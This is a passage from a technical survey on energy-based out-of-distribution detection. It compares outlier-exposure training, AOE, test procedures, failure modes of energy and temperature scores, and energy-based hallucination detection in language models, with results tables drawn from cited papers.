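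so outlier exposure lowers the negative energy of outliers too, apart from any part that comes from the mean logit $\bar z$. It puts no extra pressure on the energies of familiar images.

An outlier can score low on one of the two losses and high on the other. With ten classes, logits of 20 for every class give uniform probabilities but an energy of −22.3, which the energy loss penalises heavily. In a three-class network, logits of (0, −10, −10) give an energy of almost zero, which the energy loss does not penalise, but a softmax confidence of 99.99%. After training with the energy loss, energy is therefore the score to use for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because softmax confidence on them may still be high.

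Liu and colleagues compared the methods on WideResNets they had already trained. For outliers, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The further training ran for ten passes through the familiar data and took about six minutes on one GPU.

| Familiar data | Plain energy, FPR95 | Outlier exposure, FPR95 | Energy training, FPR95 | Classification error: before, outlier exposure, energy training |
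|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.01% | 8.53% | 3.32% | 5.16%, 5.32%, 4.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60% | 58.10% | 47.55% | 24.04%, 24.30%, 24.58% |

On CIFAR-10, energy training had a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure on all six unfamiliar datasets. On CIFAR-100, more than half of its mean advantage came from house numbers, where FPR95 was 29.0% with energy training and 65.9% with outlier exposure. The means on the other five datasets were 51.3% and 56.5%, respectively. The differences in classification error are too small to interpret with only one energy-training run per network.

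Training on outliers did not always give the best results. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, had a mean FPR95 of 54.0% without further training, which is better than outlier exposure. On resized LSUN scenes, its FPR95 was 21.2%, compared with 64.8% for energy training.

### The cost of training on outliers

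Training on outliers can change a classifier's ordinary accuracy only slightly but reduce its accuracy more under covariate shift, such as blur or a new camera. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, using images from 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet as outliers. Its accuracy under covariate shift was over 10% lower than with standard training. The network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images outside its training data, and some unusual images of known classes probably resembled the outliers. Outlier exposure may therefore do more harm than good when a classifier needs to handle such shifts.

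The benefits also depended on the outliers. In the same experiment, outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of new classes but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. The experiment did not test energy training, which does not require uncertain predictions and might reduce accuracy less. But energy training also teaches the network to separate familiar images from one particular set of outliers, so its benefits probably depend on that set too.

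One response is to avoid collecting outliers. Wu and colleagues make substitutes by altering familiar images, for example by rotating them, shuffling their parts, blurring them or reducing them to edges. They also object to the loss of Liu and colleagues on theoretical grounds. The constant $Z$ that turns energy into a density changes during training, so lowering an image's energy does not necessarily raise its density. Their alternative depends only on the difference between the energy of an altered image $\tilde x$ and that of a familiar one, so $Z$ cancels:

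$$L_{\text{diff}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{E(\tilde x) - E(x)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The published formula omits the minus sign, and training without it would push the energies the wrong way. The objection matters for estimating density, but a detector only needs to rank inputs well. The experiments are better evidence for the new loss. With a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, mean AUROC over six unfamiliar datasets rose from 80.2% for plain energy to 83.3% when training used the two margins and 88.0% when it used the difference, while accuracy hardly changed.

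Despite these averages, detection got worse on similar classes. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, AUROC fell from 79.1% to 77.4% with the margins and to 75.2% with the difference. The method also trains the network to treat rotated and blurred photographs as less familiar, which suits a system meant to flag them rather than classify them.

### AOE: learning a temperature for outlier labels

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, keep the real outliers but change their target probabilities. They argue that uniform targets ignore real similarities between outliers and known classes. A school bus, for instance, looks more like a truck than a cat. AOE takes the network's own prediction for an outlier and softens it with a temperature:

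$$q_T = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

Suppose the school bus has logits of 0 for cat, 0 for dog and 3 for truck. The network's probabilities are then 4.5%, 4.5% and 90.9%. At $T = 2$ the target becomes 15.4%, 15.4% and 69.1%, while outlier exposure would use a target of 33.3% for each class.

The temperature and the weights can be trained together with two penalties on each outlier. One measures how far $q_T$ is from uniform, and it decreases as the temperature rises. The other measures how far the network's prediction is from $q_T$, a distance that is zero at $T = 1$. The temperature is limited to between 1 and 10, and in the experiments it settled between 1.5 and 2 before declining late in training. AOE discards it after training, so the finished classifier requires no extra computation.

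The table shows AUROC for ResNet-18 networks. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and the remaining 800 classes are its training outliers. For the CIFAR networks, the training outliers are the same 597 Tiny ImageNet classes as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Outlier exposure and AOE use softmax confidence as the score.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Plain energy | Outlier exposure | AOE |
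|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 87.6% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 91.2% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.9% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 82.5% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.9% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

AOE did at least as well as outlier exposure in every row, but the only large gain was on far data for CIFAR-100. With a WideResNet in place of the ResNet-18, that gain shrank from 4.6 points to 0.8. On far data for ImageNet-200, both methods did worse than plain energy on a network trained without outliers. LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training and also uses no outliers, reached 93.3% on the same data. The near results for the CIFAR networks may be inflated, because the training outliers and one of the two near test sets both came from Tiny ImageNet, though from different classes.

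Another experiment casts some doubt on the explanation for AOE's gains. On far data for CIFAR-100, giving outliers random labels instead of uniform ones raised AUROC from 81.4% to about 84%, roughly half of AOE's improvement, even though random labels contain no information about which classes an outlier resembles. The results varied by one to two points between runs, so the exact share is uncertain. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE loses its advantage when the outliers have little in common with the known classes, because its targets then become nearly uniform.

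AOE only partly addresses the criticism of outlier exposure. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 95.1% with standard training, 94.6% with outlier exposure and 94.8% with AOE. The fall of over 10% was on images with covariate shift, which these figures don't cover.

### Choosing between the methods

The choice of method depends first on what the user can access. A user with only logits and some familiar inputs can subtract average logits or correct each task's energy. ReAct, SCALE and LTS also need the final-layer features, and Catalyst needs the feature maps from which those features are computed, so none of these four works with a service that returns only logits.

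For a convolutional network with accessible features, SCALE or LTS is a sensible first step beyond plain energy because neither needs training data to compute its scaling factor. Catalyst combined with ReAct may reduce FPR95 further if the unfamiliar inputs will probably look quite different from the familiar ones. For a transformer, softmax confidence is the baseline that other scores need to outperform, and SCALE may make detection worse. TOOD is worth trying only if the network learned its classes in stages and the average energies of those stages have drifted apart.

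Training on outliers makes sense if examples of the expected unfamiliar inputs are available, such as pictures of objects that a sorting machine often receives by mistake. Energy training gave better detection results, but outlier exposure or AOE is the more natural choice if people will also read the softmax confidence. Before replacing the old network, the user should compare both networks' accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered inputs from known classes, and test detection on a kind of unfamiliar input that was absent from training. The new network also needs its own threshold.

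## Testing a detector, and where energy and temperature fail

Published results rarely show which score will work best for a particular classifier, because the ranking of the scores changes with the network, the familiar data and the unfamiliar data. Anyone who deploys a detector therefore needs to test it on their own network, with inputs like those it will receive.

### A test procedure

1. Collect four groups of inputs that played no part in training: ordinary familiar inputs, altered inputs from known classes (covariate shift), near OOD inputs and far OOD inputs.
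2. Remove from the two OOD groups anything that shows a known class.
3. Choose temperatures, clipping limits and other settings on separate data. If that data includes outliers, their classes must not appear in the test.
4. Set the threshold on one part of the familiar inputs and keep the rest for the test.
5. Report AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD group separately, next to the results for plain softmax confidence on the same network. For the altered inputs, report the share that the detector flags and the classifier's accuracy on them.
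6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 after any change to the network or its preprocessing.

The "new" classes used to test detectors often overlap with the known ones. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with CIFAR. Yang and colleagues found "pastry dough" in an older collection of supposedly new classes, although "dough" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A test that uses this collection penalizes a detector for correctly accepting pastry dough.

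The reverse mistake is to label a class the network has learned as OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) points out that the class then remains in the data used to fit the detector, so a poor result may reflect contamination rather than a poor detector. Simulating a new class by leaving one out requires removing it before the network is trained.

Tuning on the test outliers is harder to spot. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers shared classes with the test outliers, which according to Zhang and colleagues "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". Version 1.5 separates the classes. Its CIFAR tests reserve 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for choosing settings. The other Tiny ImageNet classes still serve as a test set, so the two sets share a style.

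Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports a mean AUROC of 94.8% for a new CIFAR-10 detector, against 89.7% for a detector based on the nearest training features. But Ray trained the last stage of the new detector on 5,000 house-number images from SVHN, and other SVHN images made up one of the three test sets. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the new detector handles unfamiliar inputs that nobody anticipated.

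A detector can be tuned without real outliers by imitating them. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) take familiar images and delete the logit of the correct class, leaving only the evidence for wrong classes. They then choose the setting that best separates the original images from the altered ones. For their own detector, this gave an AUROC of 84.4% on ImageNet and 79.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.7% and 81.9% for fixed settings. The method is less suitable for energy, because deleting a logit always lowers the log-sum-exp, so the altered version of an image scores below the original at every temperature.

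Settings copied from a paper also need checking. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which tests detectors on 56 ImageNet networks, warns that default settings usually come from networks trained with a standard recipe and can bias comparisons on networks trained differently.

Altered inputs need their own line in the results because flagging them is useful only if the classifier often mislabels them. If the detector flags 40% of blurred photographs and the classifier still labels 90% of the flagged ones correctly, most of the flags waste someone's time. If it labels only 50% correctly, the flags are worth having. Averaging near and far results also hides how well a detector does on each. OpenOOD's ImageNet tests contain two near sets and three far ones, so an average over all five favours detectors that do well on the far sets, which are easier.

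The OOD groups should also be large enough to estimate FPR95 precisely. If a detector accepts 33 of 100 unfamiliar inputs, the estimate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. With 1,000 inputs and the same acceptance rate, the margin is about three points.

After a model update, an outdated threshold can go unnoticed because classification accuracy does not depend on it. If retraining raised every negative energy by 2, the old threshold might accept almost every input. Running the detector on a fixed set of familiar inputs reveals the problem quickly, since it should still flag close to 5% of them.

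### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1% of a classifier's 10,000 inputs are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs wrongly flags the other 5%, or 495 of 9,900. In tests by Liu and colleagues, energy's mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 33%. At that rate, the detector accepts 33 of the 100 OOD inputs and flags the other 67, so only 67 of its 562 alarms, or about 12%, are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD and the detector flags a share $d$ of those, the share of alarms that are right is

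$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

| Share of inputs that are OOD | True alarms per 10,000 inputs | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 67 | 495 | 12% |
| 10% | 670 | 450 | 60% |

A better score does not help much at this threshold. Even if the detector caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs, only 17% of its alarms would be right. Lowering the threshold can help more. A threshold that accepts 99.5% of familiar inputs raises about 50 false alarms, and if the detector still caught 40 of the unfamiliar inputs, 45% of its alarms would be right. Neither FPR95 nor AUROC measures how many it would catch at that threshold, so the detector should also be tested at the threshold people will use.

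The detector can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. In the 1% case, it reduces unfamiliar inputs from 1% to 0.35% of those the classifier answers. Whether that justifies 495 unnecessary checks depends on how much work each check takes and how much harm a wrong answer does.

An operator cannot tell from the number of alarms alone whether unfamiliar inputs are arriving. If none were arriving, the detector would raise 500 alarms instead of 562. That difference of 0.6 percentage points is smaller than the uncertainty in a threshold based on 1,000 held-out inputs. To find out, someone has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs.

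### Inputs scaled far from the training data

As an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, a ReLU network's softmax confidence approaches 100%. Negative energy also grows without limit if the logits average zero. Changing the temperature $T$ does not prevent this, because at any fixed $T$ negative energy is at least as large as the largest logit, which does not depend on $T$.

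For example, a two-class network with logits $(x, -x)$ might produce $x$ between 2 and 4 on familiar inputs, which gives negative energies between 2.02 and 4.00. An input with $x = 40$ has a negative energy of 40, ten times the highest score of any training example, so it looks more familiar than all of them. Such inputs occur when, for instance, a sensor starts to report millimetres instead of metres.

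If the inputs with the highest negative energies are saturated images or impossible measurements, the detector has this failure and needs an upper limit on the score as well as a lower one. Flagging everything above the 99.9th percentile of familiar scores adds one false alarm per 1,000 familiar inputs. This limit will miss inputs whose scores have risen only as far as the familiar range, so it is sensible to check separately that each input value lies within its normal range. Multiplying some held-out inputs by 2, 5 and 10 before the test shows whether a particular network has the problem.

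### Ambiguous familiar inputs and confident mistakes

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because uncertainty about which known label applies differs from unfamiliarity. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous input, and confident about an unfamiliar input that has the features of a known class.

Their ImageNet tests show both kinds of error. The AUROC for separating familiar photographs with several correct labels from ImageNet-OOD images was only about 60%. Confident mistakes on unfamiliar images kept the average FPR95 across 14 models above 60%. Larger models did better, but even the largest, the vision transformer DINOv2 ViT-G/14, had an FPR95 between 45% and 56% on ImageNet-OOD, depending on the score.

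Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final-layer features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much of the error comes from the features. A real detector can't be trained this way, because it would need examples of the inputs it is supposed to catch. For DINOv2 ViT-G/14 on ImageNet-OOD, the classifier's AUROC was still more than five points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining images. The result does still show that a very large pre-trained network can give familiar and unfamiliar images similar features.

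Another problem with distance scores is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar input. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for the unfamiliar images being tested, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten AUROC points on average. But the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so nobody can choose the right directions without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

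Some ambiguity is easier to handle than the critique suggests. FOLD, the detector of Park and colleagues, measures how sharply the log-sum-exp curves as the features change. Leaving aside a rescaling of the features, its score is

$$\sum_k p_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 - \Bigl\lVert \sum_k p_k w_k \Bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$. This is the variance of the weight vectors under the softmax probabilities, and a low value means a familiar input. A photograph that could show either of two similar dog breeds gets a low value, because the two weight vectors are close together. An image torn between a dog and a truck gets a high one. A simpler version that ignores the weights, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, treats both images alike.

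Taking the weights into account raised AUROC from 84.1% to 85.7% on ImageNet and from 86.4% to 88.7% on its 200-class subset, but made no difference on CIFAR-10, which has few closely related classes. The formula uses only the weights and the probabilities, so the improvement does not come from the offset that softmax discards.

Sorting test results by class reveals these errors. If the flagged familiar images mostly show several objects or closely related classes, ambiguity is probably the cause. If the detector accepts nearly every image of one unfamiliar class, as with the striped textures in Li and colleagues' tests, that class probably shares features with a known one. Moving the threshold to fix either problem makes the other worse.

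### Detecting a change of style

A detector can do well in a test because the unfamiliar images come from a different source rather than because they show new classes. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to separate these two causes. They started with the collection of about 21,000 categories that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from, so that familiar and new images would share a style. They removed the 1,000 classes, any broader or narrower versions of them, and every category of living thing, since biological and everyday names overlap in confusing ways. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six more checking images. The result has 31,807 images from 637 classes. Because none of these classes are animals or plants, the dataset cannot show how a detector would handle an unknown species.

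The table shows mean AUROC over 13 convolutional networks for some of the nine detectors tested. OpenImage-O contains new classes from another source. In the last column, sketches of known classes count as familiar.

| Score | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
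| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

Energy's three-point advantage over softmax confidence on OpenImage-O almost disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beat softmax confidence by as much as one point. The last column is below 50% for every score, so sketches of known classes usually scored as less familiar than photographs of new ones. Softmax confidence was the least affected.

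A photograph of an ostrich shows how this happens. The original scored higher than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD, both by softmax confidence and by energy. After a zoom, the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, higher than for 95.3% of the new-class images, but the photograph's energy score exceeded only 83.7% of them.

Yang and colleagues also computed the scores on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so a detector should perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred photographs and accept noisy ones. The scores therefore respond to some image properties unrelated to what the network learned. Noise may produce larger activations than blur does.

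The altered inputs in step 1 reveal this failure. If the detector flags most sketches, zoomed images or pictures from a new camera but accepts new classes in a familiar style, it is mainly detecting style. That may be acceptable in a system meant to notice a dirty lens, but it is a poor way to discover new species or products.

### Training that changes the size of the logits

Energy depends on the absolute size of the logits, and training methods that affect this size can change its results without affecting accuracy much. Label smoothing is a common example. It replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower value and gives the rest to the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the targets are 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. If the logits average zero, a network that meets these targets exactly gives every training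 image the same negative energy:

$$-E(x) = -\tfrac{1}{10}\,(\log 0.91 + 9 \log 0.01) = 4.15.$$

If an unfamiliar image had a confidence of 99.9%, with the remaining 0.1% spread evenly over the other classes, its negative energy would be 8.2. By both energy and softmax confidence, it would wrongly score as more familiar than every perfectly fitted training image. A narrow peak in the energies of familiar images is a sign of this problem. An upper limit on the score may then help, for a different reason than with scaled inputs.

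Logit normalisation divides the logit vector by its length before computing the training loss. Training therefore doesn't push that length toward any particular value, but the energy score still depends on it when computed from the original logits. Testing the score on both the original and the normalised logits shows which works better. A threshold set for one can't be used for the other.

Park and colleagues tested a related change on finished networks by rescaling the features of every input to length 1. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, energy's AUROC fell from 87.5% to 64.9%, while that of softmax confidence rose slightly, from 87.4% to 87.7%. They attribute energy's drop to the loss of information about feature length, but softmax confidence lost the same information and its AUROC did not fall. Temperature may explain more of the difference. Features of length 1 produce small logits,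 for which $T = 1$ is a very high temperature, as it is for raw CLIP similarities, and energy then mostly follows the mean logit. Repeating the test with a lower energy temperature would show how much of the difference is due to temperature.

Losses that act directly on feature length can do lasting damage. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) studied outlier exposure and Objectosphere, two training methods that shorten the features of outliers. On small CIFAR tests, training with outliers improved a combined measure of classification and rejection by up to 5.9 points over ordinary training. On the hardest of three ImageNet tests, where the outliers resembled the known classes, both methods did worse than ordinary training with most detection scores. The features of the known classes had shrunk along with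 those of the outliers, which the paper calls magnitude collapse.

They reproduced the effect with handwritten digits by choosing outliers that looked like a 1 or a 9. Depending on the method and score, the system correctly classified and accepted between 58.1% and 88.7% of the 1s, but more than 96.7% of the digits other than 1 and 9. An overall AUROC can hide such an imbalance, so the test results should include the share of inputs accepted from each known class.

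Adding an extra class for outliers avoided the collapse, because the network must reach high confidence for that class too, which requires long features. This method gave the best results at both scales, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that an extra class works only for inputs similar to its training examples. The two findings may be compatible, because the ImageNet tests of van den Bergh and colleagues drew their outliers and test classes from the same collection.

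Even in networks trained without special losses, feature length is an unreliable guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Many methods assume that unfamiliar inputs have shorter features, but a recent score, PostMax, assumes they have longer ones and so divides the largest logit by the feature length. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, find no consistent pattern across networks and classes. In one deliberately hard example from a large image network, the mean top logit was 8.96 for 40 familiar images of a class and 8.14 for the unfamiliar images that the network most confidently assigned to that class. A score that compares an image's features with the class averages, both before and after multiplication by the class weights, separated the two groups more clearly, with means of 0.65 and 0.37.

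Tightening the clusters of features can also make detection worse. When Ray added a loss that pulls each image's features towards the average of its class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved, but mean AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. A difference of about one point between two training runs is weak evidence, though it fits the earlier findings on neural collapse.

### Deliberately altered images

Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that small deliberate changes to images could almost completely reverse their ranking by largest logit. Ordinary test sets contain no such images, so a high AUROC is no evidence that a detector can resist deliberate attacks. A system that may be attacked needs protection that does not depend on the classifier's logits.

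### The case for detectors and current results

Defenders of these detectors can accept much of this criticism. A score does not have to measure exactly the right thing if its errors are rare enough on the inputs that arrive in practice, and many of those are far OOD. *DAVIS* (2026) reports results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six collections of house numbers, scenes and textures. Mean FPR95 was 58.4% for softmax confidence, 35.6% for energy and 30.4% for a nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance from an input's features to the closest training features. Energy did better than softmax confidence on all six.

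Li and colleagues, despite their objections, recommend extensive pre-training over many classes to anyone who uses a classifier for OOD detection. Across 54 ImageNet models, more accurate models generally had a higher AUROC for softmax confidence. Above about 75% accuracy, the pre-training data mattered more, partly because some of it included classes that were supposed to be new.

Progress on broad benchmarks looks more modest. The table gives mean AUROC over all the near and far collections in OpenOOD, as Park and colleagues list them. The column headings show which data are familiar, and the networks are ResNets.

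| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.8% | 78.6% | 87.4% | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| Softmax confidence, fitted temperature | 90.0% | 79.5% | 88.0% | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 90.0% | 80.2% | 87.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.9% | 65.8% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2% | 81.7% | 88.5% | 82.6% | 86.2% |
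| FOLD with ReAct | 92.3% | 82.2% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 87.9% |

Energy scores improved on softmax confidence by one point on average, and a temperature fitted for calibration achieved most of that gain. The best method beat softmax confidence by 3.5 points, and by 6.5 points on ImageNet.

Splitting the results into near and far shows where the gains come from. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) lists them for the two CIFAR collections:

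| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Softmax confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

For CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour score was 4.6 points better than softmax confidence on far data and no better on near data. *RankOOD* (2025) reports OpenOOD's ImageNet-200 results as the reversed FPR95, the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On far data, this share was 35.4% for softmax confidence, 34.0% with a fitted temperature and 27.3% for nearest neighbours. On near data, it was 54.8% for softmax confidence, with or without the fitted temperature, and a worse 60.2% for nearest neighbours.

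Energy's large gains on CIFAR-10 also did not appear under the reversed measure in OpenOOD's results. To catch 95% of unfamiliar images, energy had to reject 48.2% of familiar ones, while softmax confidence had to reject 37.2%. This does not contradict the figures from *DAVIS*, because energy can be better at a threshold that rejects few familiar inputs and worse at one that catches nearly all unfamiliar inputs. The networks and test collections also differed. Someone who can tolerate many false alarms but few misses should therefore compare the scores at a strict threshold before replacing softmax confidence.

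Recent results for distance scores conflict even more. *MahaVar* (2026) adds to the Mahalanobis distance a measure of how much an input's distances to the different classes vary. Averaged over a ResNet-50 and two transformers trained on ImageNet, this score beat all the softmax, energy and nearest-neighbour scores in the comparison on both near collections. *MARVEL* (2026) found the opposite on three collections of medical images. Softmax confidence had AUROCs of 90.9%, 85.2% and 91.7%, 2 to 7 points higher than energy and 15 to 21 points higher than the plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances. *MARVEL* compares the scores only on networks trained with a special method for data in which some classes are rare, so its ranking may not apply to an ordinary medical classifier.

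## Energy and temperature in language models

A language model writes text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. As in an image classifier, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

People using a language model usually want to know whether its answer is true, rather than whether the question came from the training distribution. Models make mistakes on familiar subjects too. Detecting fluent but false output, which researchers call hallucination, is closer to failure detection than to OOD detection. On ImageNet, energy was worse than softmax confidence at failure detection.

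Answers from language models have many tokens and many possible wordings. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 99%, the whole answer has a probability of only about 82%. "Ottawa" and "The capital is Ottawa" state the same fact, but a model that divides its probability between them may appear to have low confidence in it.

### Token-level energy scores

Let $z_t(v)$ be the logit of token $v$ at step $t$, and let $x_t$ be the token that the model actually produced. Then

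$$z_t(x_t) = \log p_t(x_t) + \log \sum_v e^{z_t(v)}.$$

Averaging the log-probability, the log-sum-exp or the logit over the tokens of an answer gives three different scores. The average log-probability doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit at a step. The average log-sum-exp is the ordinary energy score with its sign reversed, and at each step it depends only on the preceding text, not on the token produced next. The average logit of the produced tokens is the sum of the other two scores, and several papers on language models also call its negative "energy".

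*HalluField* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses "energy" in a different sense. It defines the "free energy" of a token as $-\log p_t(x_t)$ and studies how it changes with temperature. Despite its name, this quantity does not change when the same constant is added to every logit, as with any log-probability.

### Semantic Energy

A widely used detector, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. A second model typically puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If a group $C$ has a share $p(C)$ of the samples, the score is

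$$H = -\sum_C p(C) \log p(C).$$

High entropy means the answers contradict each other, which suggests the model is guessing. Entropy is zero when every sample has the same meaning, so a false answer can look reliable if the model keeps repeating it. Li, Dai and Li (2026) found in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

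Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, designed a score for this case. It works as follows:

1. Sample $n$ answers to the question and group them by meaning.
2. For each answer, average the logits of the tokens it contains.
3. For each group, add up these averages and divide by $n$.
4. Use the result as the confidence in any answer from that group.

The published score has the opposite sign, so that low energy means high confidence. With $L_i$ for the number of tokens in answer $i$, the confidence is

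$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{L_i} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} z_t(x_t).$$

This equals the group's share of the samples multiplied by its average logit. Suppose a model gives five matching answers to each of two questions, with an average logit of 24 for the first and 17 for the second. Semantic entropy is zero for both, but Semantic Energy ranks the answer to the first question as more reliable.

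Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on factual questions from Chinese SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The AUROCs in the table measure how well each score separates correct answers from wrong ones. The last two columns cover only questions on which all samples agreed, so semantic entropy has an AUROC of 50% there by construction.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, all samples agree | Wrong answers, all samples agree |
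|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% | 14% |

Unanimous answers were wrong quite often. On these questions, Semantic Energy scored an average of 13.4 points higher than semantic entropy, but it still misranked at least a third of the pairs of right and wrong answers.

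The comparison does not show that logits are better than probabilities. Semantic entropy gives every unanimous answer the same score, so any score correlated with correctness would beat it on those answers. The average log-probability of the tokens also varies between unanimous answers, but the experiment did not include it as a baseline.

Another approach is to make the model repeat itself less. Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned models on several wordings of each correct answer, expecting false answers to start contradicting each other. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 73.2% to as much as 83.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 80.3%, so the varied wordings account for only part of the gain.

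### Testing what the offset adds

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, compared average logits with average log-probabilities. They took 1,323 scientific papers, each with its background, research question and 16 candidate hypotheses, one of which the paper's authors had pursued. The model scored the text of each candidate separately, and the table shows how often the real hypothesis came first. Random guessing would put it first 6% of the time.

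| Model | Average log-probability | Average logit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8% | 24.9% |
| Phi-4 | 32.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| All seven | 33.1% | 32.8% |

The two scores differ only by the log-sum-exp term, so this experiment isolates its effect. The term helped three models, hurt the other four and made almost no difference on average. The eight-point drops for Phi-4 and Gemma 4 are well outside the margins of error, although Rajwal and colleagues describe the two scores as roughly comparable for these models.

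The paper includes the caveat that the smallest model's 53.1% is the best of 14 combinations of model and score, so the figure probably overstates what a user would get. The real hypotheses may also have been better written than the alternatives, in which case both scores partly measured fluency. All seven models ranked the real hypothesis first for 167 papers with log-probabilities but for only three with logits. Gemma 2's poor result explains part of that difference, since a single failing model prevents unanimity.

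Studies of question answering have mostly used energy as a baseline. *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate right from wrong answers on mathematics, theorems, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across 16 combinations of model and test, the mean AUROC was 59.9% for softmax confidence, 60.2% after temperature scaling and 61.8% for energy. The paper's own detector, which measures how the network's internal representations differ between tokens and change between layers, averaged 72.5%.

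Energy's AUROC varied widely around its average. On reading comprehension, it was 94.3% for a Llama model with additional reasoning training, but the same model's AUROC on theorems was 49.4%. For Llama 2 on reading comprehension it was 39.5%, so wrong answers usually scored as more reliable than right ones. Reversing the score's sign would have helped in that case but made the results much worse in others. Users therefore need labelled answers from the same model and type of question to find out whether high scores indicate right or wrong answers.

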